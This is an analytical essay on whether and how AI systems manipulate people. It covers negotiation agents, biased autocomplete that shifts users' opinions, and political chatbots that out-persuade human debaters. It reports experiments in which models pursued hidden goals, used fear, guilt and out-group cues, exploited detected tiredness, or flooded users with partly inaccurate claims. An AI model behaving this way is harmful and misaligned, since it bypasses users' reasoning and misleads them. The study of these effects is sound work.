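Several large companies, including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, already use AI agents to negotiate, according to MIT Sloan (2026). In the same year, Smolinski and colleagues published ethical guidelines for such agents in *Group Decision and Negotiation*. One of their concerns is that an agent could exploit unconscious priming "far more precisely" than a human negotiator, and they cite Bargh's experiments as evidence.

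Replication Index criticises them for not mentioning the failed replication, and asks why an agent would need subliminal methods. The agent could learn which arguments appeal to a particular person, present an offer as scarce or prestigious, flatter them, or create a sense of urgency. The person would see every word and might still pay more. Replication Index concludes that personalised persuasion in full view is a more plausible danger than subliminal cues, and the evidence on priming supports this.

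However, people can see a message without knowing how it affects them. A buyer who reads "this price ends in ten minutes" knows about the deadline but may not realise how far it has stopped them comparing prices. Flattery can work the same way. Several methods on Replication Index's list are therefore also subrational influence, even though they are fully visible. Smolinski and colleagues seem to have chosen poor evidence for a reasonable worry that an agent may influence people in ways they don't recognise.

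Warmth is another visible method of influence. MIT Sloan reports that Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found it was consistently associated with better outcomes for AI negotiators. The finding comes from a competition between AI agents, so it does not show how a person would respond. But it gives companies a reason to make their agents warm, and a customer may take the warmth as a sign that the agent is on their side.

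An agent can also hide what it knows about the other person. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that estimates people's emotions from their faces and uses those estimates to get a better deal. The researchers warn that a selfish version could make aggressive offers when it detected tiredness or frustration. The person would see the offer but would not know why it came at that moment. The European Commission gives a similar example of manipulation, in which a company secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

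The researchers want companies to obtain informed consent and tell people that the agent is adapting to their expressions. This disclosure may help people more than disclosing a default does, because someone who learns that an agent is reading their face can turn off the camera, while someone who learns about a default may still never change it.

*PRISMA* (2026) presents a more cooperative negotiation system, which responds to emotions to reach agreements that benefit both sides. Its designers say that it must not pressure or manipulate users, who can decline any proposal and see the system's reasons for choosing a strategy. Seeing those reasons helps users examine how the system is influencing them. The freedom to decline offers less protection, because even a tired person facing an aggressive offer is free to decline it.

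How much of this is wrong also depends on what people have agreed to. A sales manager bargaining with Walmart's agent expects it to press every advantage, but someone who asks a shop's friendly chatbot about a discount may think it is trying to help. Telling that customer plainly that the chatbot is bargaining for the shop would probably protect them better than banning hidden words.

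## Writing assistants that suggest the next words: influence that nobody intended

An autocomplete tool, which suggests how a half-written sentence might continue, can favour one side of a question without anyone intending it. Language models are trained on text people have written, and may reproduce opinions that are common in it. If the suggestions then change what users think, it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated them. By contrast, a shop that sets its chatbot to bargain has a purpose it could disclose to the customer.

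### From what people write to what they believe

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. Two other groups had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. In one of these groups, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad.

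Sentences written with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group's to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Participants still did much of the writing themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63 percent of their sentences on average. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the favourable group said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

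Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already shared the assistant's view found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed with it.

This experiment covered a single topic and measured opinions only after the writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues went further in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.

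About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions still shifted. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the people who accepted nothing were probably less sympathetic to the tests to begin with, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with slanted suggestions from GPT-4. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.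 The opinions of people who saw such suggestions moved towards the suggested position, while the control group's opinions did not change. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, but the experiment split its participants among four topics and several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work and now wonders whether they need to appear next to the biased suggestions. That would fit the research on repeated statements, where general warnings did little but casting doubt on particular claims helped more.

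These experiments measured only short-term effects. Someone who uses the same tool every day might drift further, or might learn to ignore it.

### Why writing changes the writer's mind

Good arguments in the suggestions probably explain part of the influence, but not all of it. In the first of the two later experiments, a further group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. Jakesch and colleagues also found that people leaned towards the assistant's side from their first sentence, whereas a series of convincing arguments should have won them over gradually.

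Writing may itself persuade the writer. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three ways this could happen:

- **Cognitive dissonance:** people adjust the opinion they report so that it matches what they have just written.
- **Self-perception:** people who are unsure what they think infer it from what they wrote.
- **Biased scanning:** arguments for one side come to mind more easily after people have spent time on them.

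The experiments can't distinguish between these three, but all of them could apply to people who accepted none of the suggested words, if the suggestions still changed what they wrote about.

There is evidence that writing assistants influence what people write. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often stopped developing their own ideas to judge the assistant's suggestion. If they roughly agreed with it, they kept it and added examples from their own lives. One had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Others argued against a suggestion, and so wrote about a topic the assistant had introduced.

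In the logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. That figure may overstate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have received suggestions about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends.

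A suggestion might also make a view seem common. Autocomplete usually offers what people are likely to write next, so a user might take "the death penalty should be illegal" as a sign that most people would finish the sentence that way. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants how common they thought the view was. They considered whether participants went along with the assistant because they wanted to do what was expected of them, and found little sign of this in participants' comments. But 84 percent of those who held the view the assistant suggested thought it was knowledgeable, so some may have deferred to it as an expert.

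People sometimes defer to AI systems that offer no argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33 percent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

The argument from respect applies differently to each mechanism. Someone who changes their mind because bullying comes to mind more easily is still weighing reasons, but a lopsided sample of them. Someone who infers their opinion from a paragraph that a machine half wrote is relying on a mistake about whose opinion the paragraph expressed.

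### Slants in ordinary tools

In all of the autocomplete experiments, the researchers built in the slant themselves. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o without steering them towards any view, to find out what ordinary tools do. In the study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. For each paragraph, a model wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

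With AI help, writers came across as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also seemed richer and better educated. The three models distorted nearly every measure in the same direction. Writers mostly disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time.

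The likely cause is that developers train models to produce answers that human raters like, and raters may like confident ones. Other slants may come from the training text. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a slant toward Western writing styles, which few developers would have chosen.

Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appear to others, not what writers come to believe. The evidence therefore shows that deliberate slants change beliefs and that ordinary tools have unplanned slants. It is reasonable to infer that unplanned slants also change beliefs, but the effect may be smaller, since an ordinary model rarely favors one side of a question as strongly as the models in the experiments did.

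### Manipulation as hidden influence

Suppose an autocomplete tool's suggestions lean against the death penalty only because its training text did, and its users come to lean the same way. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on whether this case counts.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The slanted tool seems to fit this definition, because most participants in the experiments noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them.

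However, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version of the definition, in which manipulators act intentionally and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Nobody does that here, so the tool's influence is hidden but isn't manipulation under the full definition.

In the second Williams-Ceci experiment, people who received a warning knew that the suggestions were biased but could not see their own opinions shifting. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what has to be hidden for an influence to count as hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the influence came about. If knowing about the bias is enough to make the influence open, the warning made it open without weakening it.

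Klenk also objects that this account puts some of the burden on victims, because it suggests that people could protect themselves by learning to spot manipulation. The failed warnings support his objection. He adds that some manipulation is not hidden. House buyers, for example, may know why the estate agent has baked cookies before the viewing.

### Manipulation as inducing a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice at hand. Nagging and peer pressure were a problem for this account because they don't always put someone in a faulty state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's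 2025 book therefore defines manipulation more broadly, as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. A teenager who smokes to stop his friends' teasing, while still thinking he shouldn't, makes the second kind of mistake.

Under the 1996 version of the mistake account, a slant that nobody designed does not count as manipulation, because nobody tried to influence anyone. Klenk reads a 2020 version as also requiring an intention. If the account keeps that requirement, the slant still does not count.

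If we drop the requirement of intent, we still have to identify the user's mistake. It is more plausibly in the attention of a user who now opposes the death penalty than in their beliefs, which are not necessarily false. One-sided suggestions may have led them to think a lot about cruelty and very little about the victims of crime. Many users also wrongly believe that the suggestions are balanced.

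But it is hard to say how much attention each consideration deserves. Some writers on manipulation settle such questions by asking what the manipulator regards as a mistake. This works for con artists, who know their story is false, but not for a tool with no view of its own. We would need an objective standard, and people who disagree about the death penalty will probably disagree about that standard too.

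### Manipulation as carelessness about reasons

Klenk's account of manipulation has two conditions. The influence must be aimed at some goal, which excludes pure accidents, and the means must not have been chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. He first called the second condition carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about giving people reasons.

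On Klenk's account, manipulation does not have to be intended. Cardiff University's blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), which sets out this view, gives the example of YouTube's recommendations. Their purpose is to keep people watching, so their influence is not accidental, even if nobody chose any particular video for its effect.

On Klenk's account, whether the autocomplete is manipulative depends on what its developer trained it to do. If training rewarded suggestions that users accepted, the tool has the goal of getting people to press the tab key, and it offers whatever wording achieves this, whether or not the wording reveals a reason. Its influence on what people write is then manipulative. Its influence on what they believe is a side effect, and the account is less clear about side effects. If the tool only learned to predict the next word,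 there is even less reason to think it aims at any effect on its users.

One could object that the account covers too much, since an autocomplete that turns "Kind reg" into "Kind regards" doesn't aim to reveal reasons either. Klenk recognises the general risk that all generative AI might count as manipulative, and he suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. We can treat any difference as a sign of indifference. "Kind regards" would stay the same, but the sentence about the death penalty would sometimes have been a point for the other side or a question.

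This makes Klenk's account the most useful of the three for unintended slants, because it focuses on how a developer trained a system rather than on a motive nobody had. It still needs a clearer explanation of what it means to reveal reasons.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues focused on manipulation that a system's designers do not intend. They thought no single definition was ready for use, and proposed examining AI systems along four axes.

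| Axis | Question | Slanted autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does influencing people earn the system more reward in training? | No, if it only learned to predict text; possibly, if training rewarded accepted suggestions |
| Intent | Can we understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective? | Probably not |
| Covertness | How unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them? | Mostly unaware, in the experiments |
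| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been without it? | Depends on the topic and on what they do as a result |

The incentive axis matters most for repairing the tool. If a slant came from the training text, a developer could correct it by changing that text. But if training rewarded the tool whenever users accepted a suggestion, and users readily accept confident one-sided sentences, further training might bring the slant back.

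Carroll and colleagues point out that people's opinions also change without manipulation, so comparing users with their earlier selves can mislead. The second Williams-Ceci experiment largely solves this problem with a control group, whose opinions did not move. It shows that the suggestions caused the change, but not that the change was bad for anyone. A person who has moved half a point on fracking may be no worse off, and may even be closer to the truth. The remaining complaint is about process harm, because the tool helped form an opinion that the person believes they reached alone.

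### Who is responsible for a slant in the training data

Several parties could be responsible for this influence. The people who wrote the training text could hardly have foreseen this use of it. Users choose whether to accept a suggestion and are responsible for what they publish, but it would be unfair to blame them for a shift in opinion that they didn't notice and that a warning did not prevent. That leaves the company that trained the model and the company that built it into an email program or word processor.

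Carroll and colleagues hold that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably. Designers can examine and change the suggestions, which users can't do. The same reasoning applies to the company that builds the model into its product, to the extent that it controls when suggestions appear and which ones users see.

Before 2023, a developer could fairly say it did not know about the slant, but that is a poor excuse now that several published experiments have shown what to look for. A developer could have the tool complete a few thousand openings such as "In my view" on disputed topics and count how often it takes each side, without surveying people's beliefs.

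Once the developer has the results, it knows that the slant affects what users believe. If it keeps the slant because users like the confident prose, it is negligent or reckless, as a pharmacist would be who kept using scales that are pleasant to handle after discovering that they read too low. The narrower version of the argument from respect does not quite cover this case, because it concerns influence that someone selects or knowingly keeps for its effect on belief or choice, and the developer wants the prose and merely tolerates the effect. Some philosophers would still call it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only pursue an aim while being reckless about the means.

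### What to do after measuring it

The easiest response is to tell users about the slant. Honesty requires at least this much, but the evidence suggests that it isn't enough. Warnings failed in the Williams-Ceci experiment, and Röttger and colleagues tested notices about distortion in a study of another 669 writers. Some saw a notice, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and had to acknowledge it twice. The notices made no reliable difference to how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

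Röttger and colleagues next tried to reduce this exaggeration. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference. They also trained two models on readers' ratings, one to predict how extreme an AI paragraph would seem and the other to predict how extreme the writer's own version would seem. The assistant then wrote several candidates, and the system picked the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration by 55 percent.

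But writers liked the corrected paragraphs less. The share who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 59 to 49 percent, probably because the corrections also made the writers seem less clear and less confident. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to make such corrections.

Developers have this obligation even without an incentive to meet it, but users' preferences also matter. Many writers said they chose the AI's version because it expressed their opinion better than they had. But the same writers said they did not want to seem more extreme, and nearly half of those who received the corrected version still preferred it to their own. A developer that knows this should at least offer the corrected version, and popularity alone does not justify making the exaggerated one the default.

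A slant in opinions is harder to correct than an exaggeration, which the developer can tone down to match the writer's own view. If a tool leans against the death penalty, the developer could make it argue each side half the time, but equal time would be misleading on questions where the evidence clearly favours one answer, as it does on some questions about genetically modified food. By picking any balance, the developer chooses the influence, which is closer to deliberately steering the model.

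Autocomplete could avoid this problem by finishing words and routine phrases but stopping when the next words would take a side on a disputed question. Bhat and colleagues similarly propose showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving those that could change the topic or stance to a sidebar, preferably with alternatives. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of autocomplete experiments, himself asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts.

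Leaving people to finish "In my view" for themselves would slow them down very little. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, writers took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5 percent sooner, partly because they spent so long reading suggestions. Developers might still object that the change would make the tool less useful, but the time lost would be small.

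## Chatbots that argue politics: whether rational persuasion is the safe alternative

Chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, often more than anyone could check, and some of it is false. This weakens the case for letting a model try to persuade people as long as it sticks to evidence and argument. Part of that case is that a chatbot arguing openly for a policy seems less worrying than an autocomplete tool that puts an opinion into someone's own sentence, because the user can see which words are the chatbot's, ask for evidence and answer back. The argument from respect also seems to support open persuasion, since it requires anyone who wants to change a person's mind to offer considerations that the person can weigh.

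### Google DeepMind's manipulation trials

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on three subjects. Some participants considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and some chose between two invented food supplements. Each person first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

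- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues to reach it
- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information
- no chatbot, only a set of cards to turn over, slanted towards one option

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

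The trials measured process harm and outcome harm separately. To measure process harm, the researchers had an AI judge check the chatbots' replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the one that had only a hidden goal. To measure outcome harm, the researchers counted how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour in the intended direction.

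In the table, "switched sides" is the share of people who crossed over after starting on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards. "Became much firmer" is the share of everyone else who moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| Subject | Change in belief | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
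| Policy | Became much firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Became much firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health | Switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Became much firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy topics, a chatbot told to manipulate people used manipulative cues more than three times as often as one without that instruction, but the instruction made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition, though neither significantly increased donations.

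One possible reason is that some cues help and others backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. A simple count of cues combines both kinds. But the chatbot may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, so these correlations do not show that guilt puts people off. Alternatively, the cues may have had little effect. Even the chatbot told to manipulate used none in about 70 percent of its replies, and both chatbots could have persuaded people mostly with ordinary information.

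Outside policy, the instruction to manipulate did make the chatbot more effective at changing health beliefs and at strengthening people's existing preferences in finance. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the AI judge only on those. The finding that more cues do not bring more success therefore rests mainly on the policy conversations.

In the health domain, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. It also got fewer people to switch sides, but that gap could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they were written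 as vivid reviews from other users, one of whom was "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, which also limits how far the findings generalise. The cue rates are approximate, because the AI judge was 95 percent accurate on clear examples of the cues but agreed with ordinary people only 57 percent of the time on harder ones.

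The measures of harm are also indirect. A person who moves their savings into a steadier fund after talking to a chatbot may be better off, and the researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". A reply without any of the eight cues is not necessarily rational persuasion, either. The paper defines rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, and both chatbots hid theirs. They would also fail the disclosure test unless they could have told participants what they were trying to achieve. And counting cues would miss a chatbot that persuades by making a large number of claims.

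### Why information works so well

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which had been told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or asking questions and listening.

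The most persuasive strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people's agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values and an approach built on listening both did worse than that basic instruction. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

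Personalisation, which OpenAI's rules on political persuasion single out, mattered much less. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some also used details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Other researchers have found larger effects. According to the DeepMind paper, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. An assistant that has talked with someone every day for a year would also know far more about them than the tested models did, so its personalisation could have a larger effect.

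Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern among voters in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. This is a change in a survey score, not the percentage who changed their vote. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in Canada and Poland, and their chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in *Science* on both projects, notes that Lin and colleagues detected no benefit from personalisation. It says AI persuades effectively, "although not extraordinarily".

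Later experiments suggest that "not extraordinarily" is too modest, at least for written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn large bonuses. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

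The researchers then slowed one chatbot down and shortened its replies. It wrote about 55 words after a minute and a half, as the debaters did, instead of almost 300 words immediately. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed how much the chatbot could write. But they changed its speed and reply length together, so they can't isolate the effect of the claims.

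Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. Either way, people could be weighing reasons. But they may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. That would be subrational influence, similar to how longer AI explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

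The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting damage unless it takes place shortly before a vote.

### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

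The false claims do not seem to have made these chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, and it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps models make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to find 20 for one side. If so, replacing the false claims with true ones would cause little loss of persuasive power, and developers would have one less excuse for tolerating them.

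Users are unlikely to force the change themselves. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The models differed widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. The accuracy of what people hear therefore depends heavily on the developer, and people can't judge it by how informative the conversation felt.

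### A comparison with organised deliberation

A standard would help to distinguish good changes of mind from bad ones after people talk to a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they ask for their views again. The change shows roughly what the public might think after considering the issue properly.

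Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed one group of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a model about travel. Unlike the chatbots in the other experiments, these models were told to act as discussion partners and had no position to defend.

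Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Talking about travel had no such effect, so discussing the proposals seems to have caused the shift. The six models influenced people in very similar ways, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

However, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on an eleven-point scale in the deliberative polls, while it was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that people in a deliberative poll meet someone who would lose out under the policy they favour.

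This comparison is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which policy is right, but it doesn't show why opinions changed. A chatbot that overwhelmed people with claims would pass the test if it happened to move their opinions in the same direction as the polls did. A good average match could also hide a slant on a few questions. If a model pushed users against regulating AI companies but showed no slant on other questions, the overall correlation might barely change. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, and are particularly concerned about those that would benefit the model's developer.

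The polls can also be wrong or out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot with better information might properly lead people to a different conclusion, so the researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

### When there are too many reasons to weigh

In *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna asks what could be wrong with using AI to persuade people if it gives them genuine reasons. McKenna takes a definition of rational persuasion from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On this definition, you rationally persuade someone if you change their mind only by giving them reasons, they change it because they recognise some of those reasons, and you intend all of this. McKenna applies the intention condition to the people who deploy the AI, because an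 AI may not have intentions.

A conversation containing 37 claims can easily meet this definition, since the listener has to recognise only some of the reasons. But to deliberate, people also have to compare the reasons, decide how much each one matters and ask what the speaker has left out. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter 37 reasons to oppose a new tram line. Checking each one for two minutes would take about an hour and a quarter, while the conversations in the first of the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. The voter may accept the conclusion because they can't answer every point in time, even though they could have answered any one of them.

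This would impair deliberation, as in the case of Gorin's frightened citizens, but through argument instead of fear. The chatbot doesn't need to intend it. In one of the 2025 experiments, a program chose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would change the person's mind most. If such a program selects facts, it selects them for their predicted persuasive effect, which is close to what Claudia Mills meant by treating reasons as causal levers. On Klenk's account, this could be manipulation even if every fact were true.

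The experiments show that people accept arguments they have not checked, but it is less certain that people were too overwhelmed to think. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. But opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and the chatbots' effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders. People also said they learned more from the unrestricted chatbot than from the slowed-down one, though this is weak evidence because they were unable to spot false claims.

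### Arguments for hire

McKenna denies that changing one's mind because of a chatbot's arguments is simply irrational. Someone who hears good reasons to cut a tax, thinks about them and becomes more supportive of the cut has responded to evidence in the normal way. People have to trust the chatbot for any facts they can't check, but the same is true of a human source.

McKenna's main objection is that AI resembles the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who sold skill in argument. A language model will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is acceptable, depending on what it is asked. It has no belief to defend and no reputation to lose. McKenna grants that this lack of a stake can be harmless, since people with a stake in the outcome often lie. McKenna sees a greater danger in the "marketplace of arguments". People need a fair sample of the arguments on each side of an issue, and a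 few companies could produce so many for one side that people hardly hear the others.

The comparison with sophistry is weaker than this worry about balance. Barristers also argue for whoever hires them, and the elite debaters picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. But a barrister faces an opponent in front of a judge who hears both, while a voter alone with a campaign's chatbot hears only one side. The chatbot could mislead the voter about the tram line using only true statements, by listing every cost and leaving out the passengers it would carry.

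Some of McKenna's assumptions are now out of date. McKenna wrote when studies suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people, and doubted that it would become much more so. AI's later victory over elite debaters strengthens the case for concern. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI may not remain in the hands of a few companies. Campaigns on both sides could then use it, which might restore some balance but would also double the number of claims a voter has to check, from 37 to 74.

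*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises a more general problem. If AI can make a convincing case for almost anything, true or false, then finding a case convincing is no longer much evidence that its conclusion is true. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. For example, a wall's red appearance is little evidence that it is red once you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Polished AI prose raises the same problem, but people usually think they can avoid being taken in by style if they attend to the argument.

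The problem is not yet this severe. If most of a chatbot's claims are accurate, its arguments still give some reason to believe its conclusion. But a person who knows that a chatbot would have argued just as well for the other side should trust its selection of facts less, even when each fact is correct.

### Reasons that nobody asked for

People can also object to an argument that is true, balanced and short. In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), which McKenna cites, George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can itself be disrespectful, because it may express doubt that they can work the matter out themselves and may intrude on their opportunity to do so. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she will spend Sunday reading about a referendum and deciding how to vote. On Friday, he sends her a careful list of points she should consider. He has neither lied to her nor bypassed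 her reasoning, but she may reasonably feel that he has done her thinking for her.

The first premise of the argument from respect is that people should address one another as reasoners. If Tsai is right, offering reasons is not always enough to show respect, because their timing and the attitude behind them also matter. Blumenthal-Barby makes a similar point with an example of two doctors and a graphic video, which is objectionable only when the doctor thinks the patient is an idiot.

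Tsai's objection applies only partly to political chatbots. Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good, whereas a campaign that wants votes usually has another aim. A chatbot also may not have a low opinion of the user to express. And someone who asks for the arguments about a tram line has invited them. The objection fits better when an assistant volunteers its case, as when a user asks only where a polling station is and the reply also argues for voting a particular way. Even then, one unwanted paragraph is a small wrong, and a rule against ever volunteering reasons would stop an assistant from warning a user that a medicine is dangerous.

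### Form or responsiveness to evidence

A developer could draw the line by the form of the influence, allowing arguments and restricting everything else. It could instead ask whether the influence is evidence-responsive, meaning that its effect would change if the relevant facts were different.

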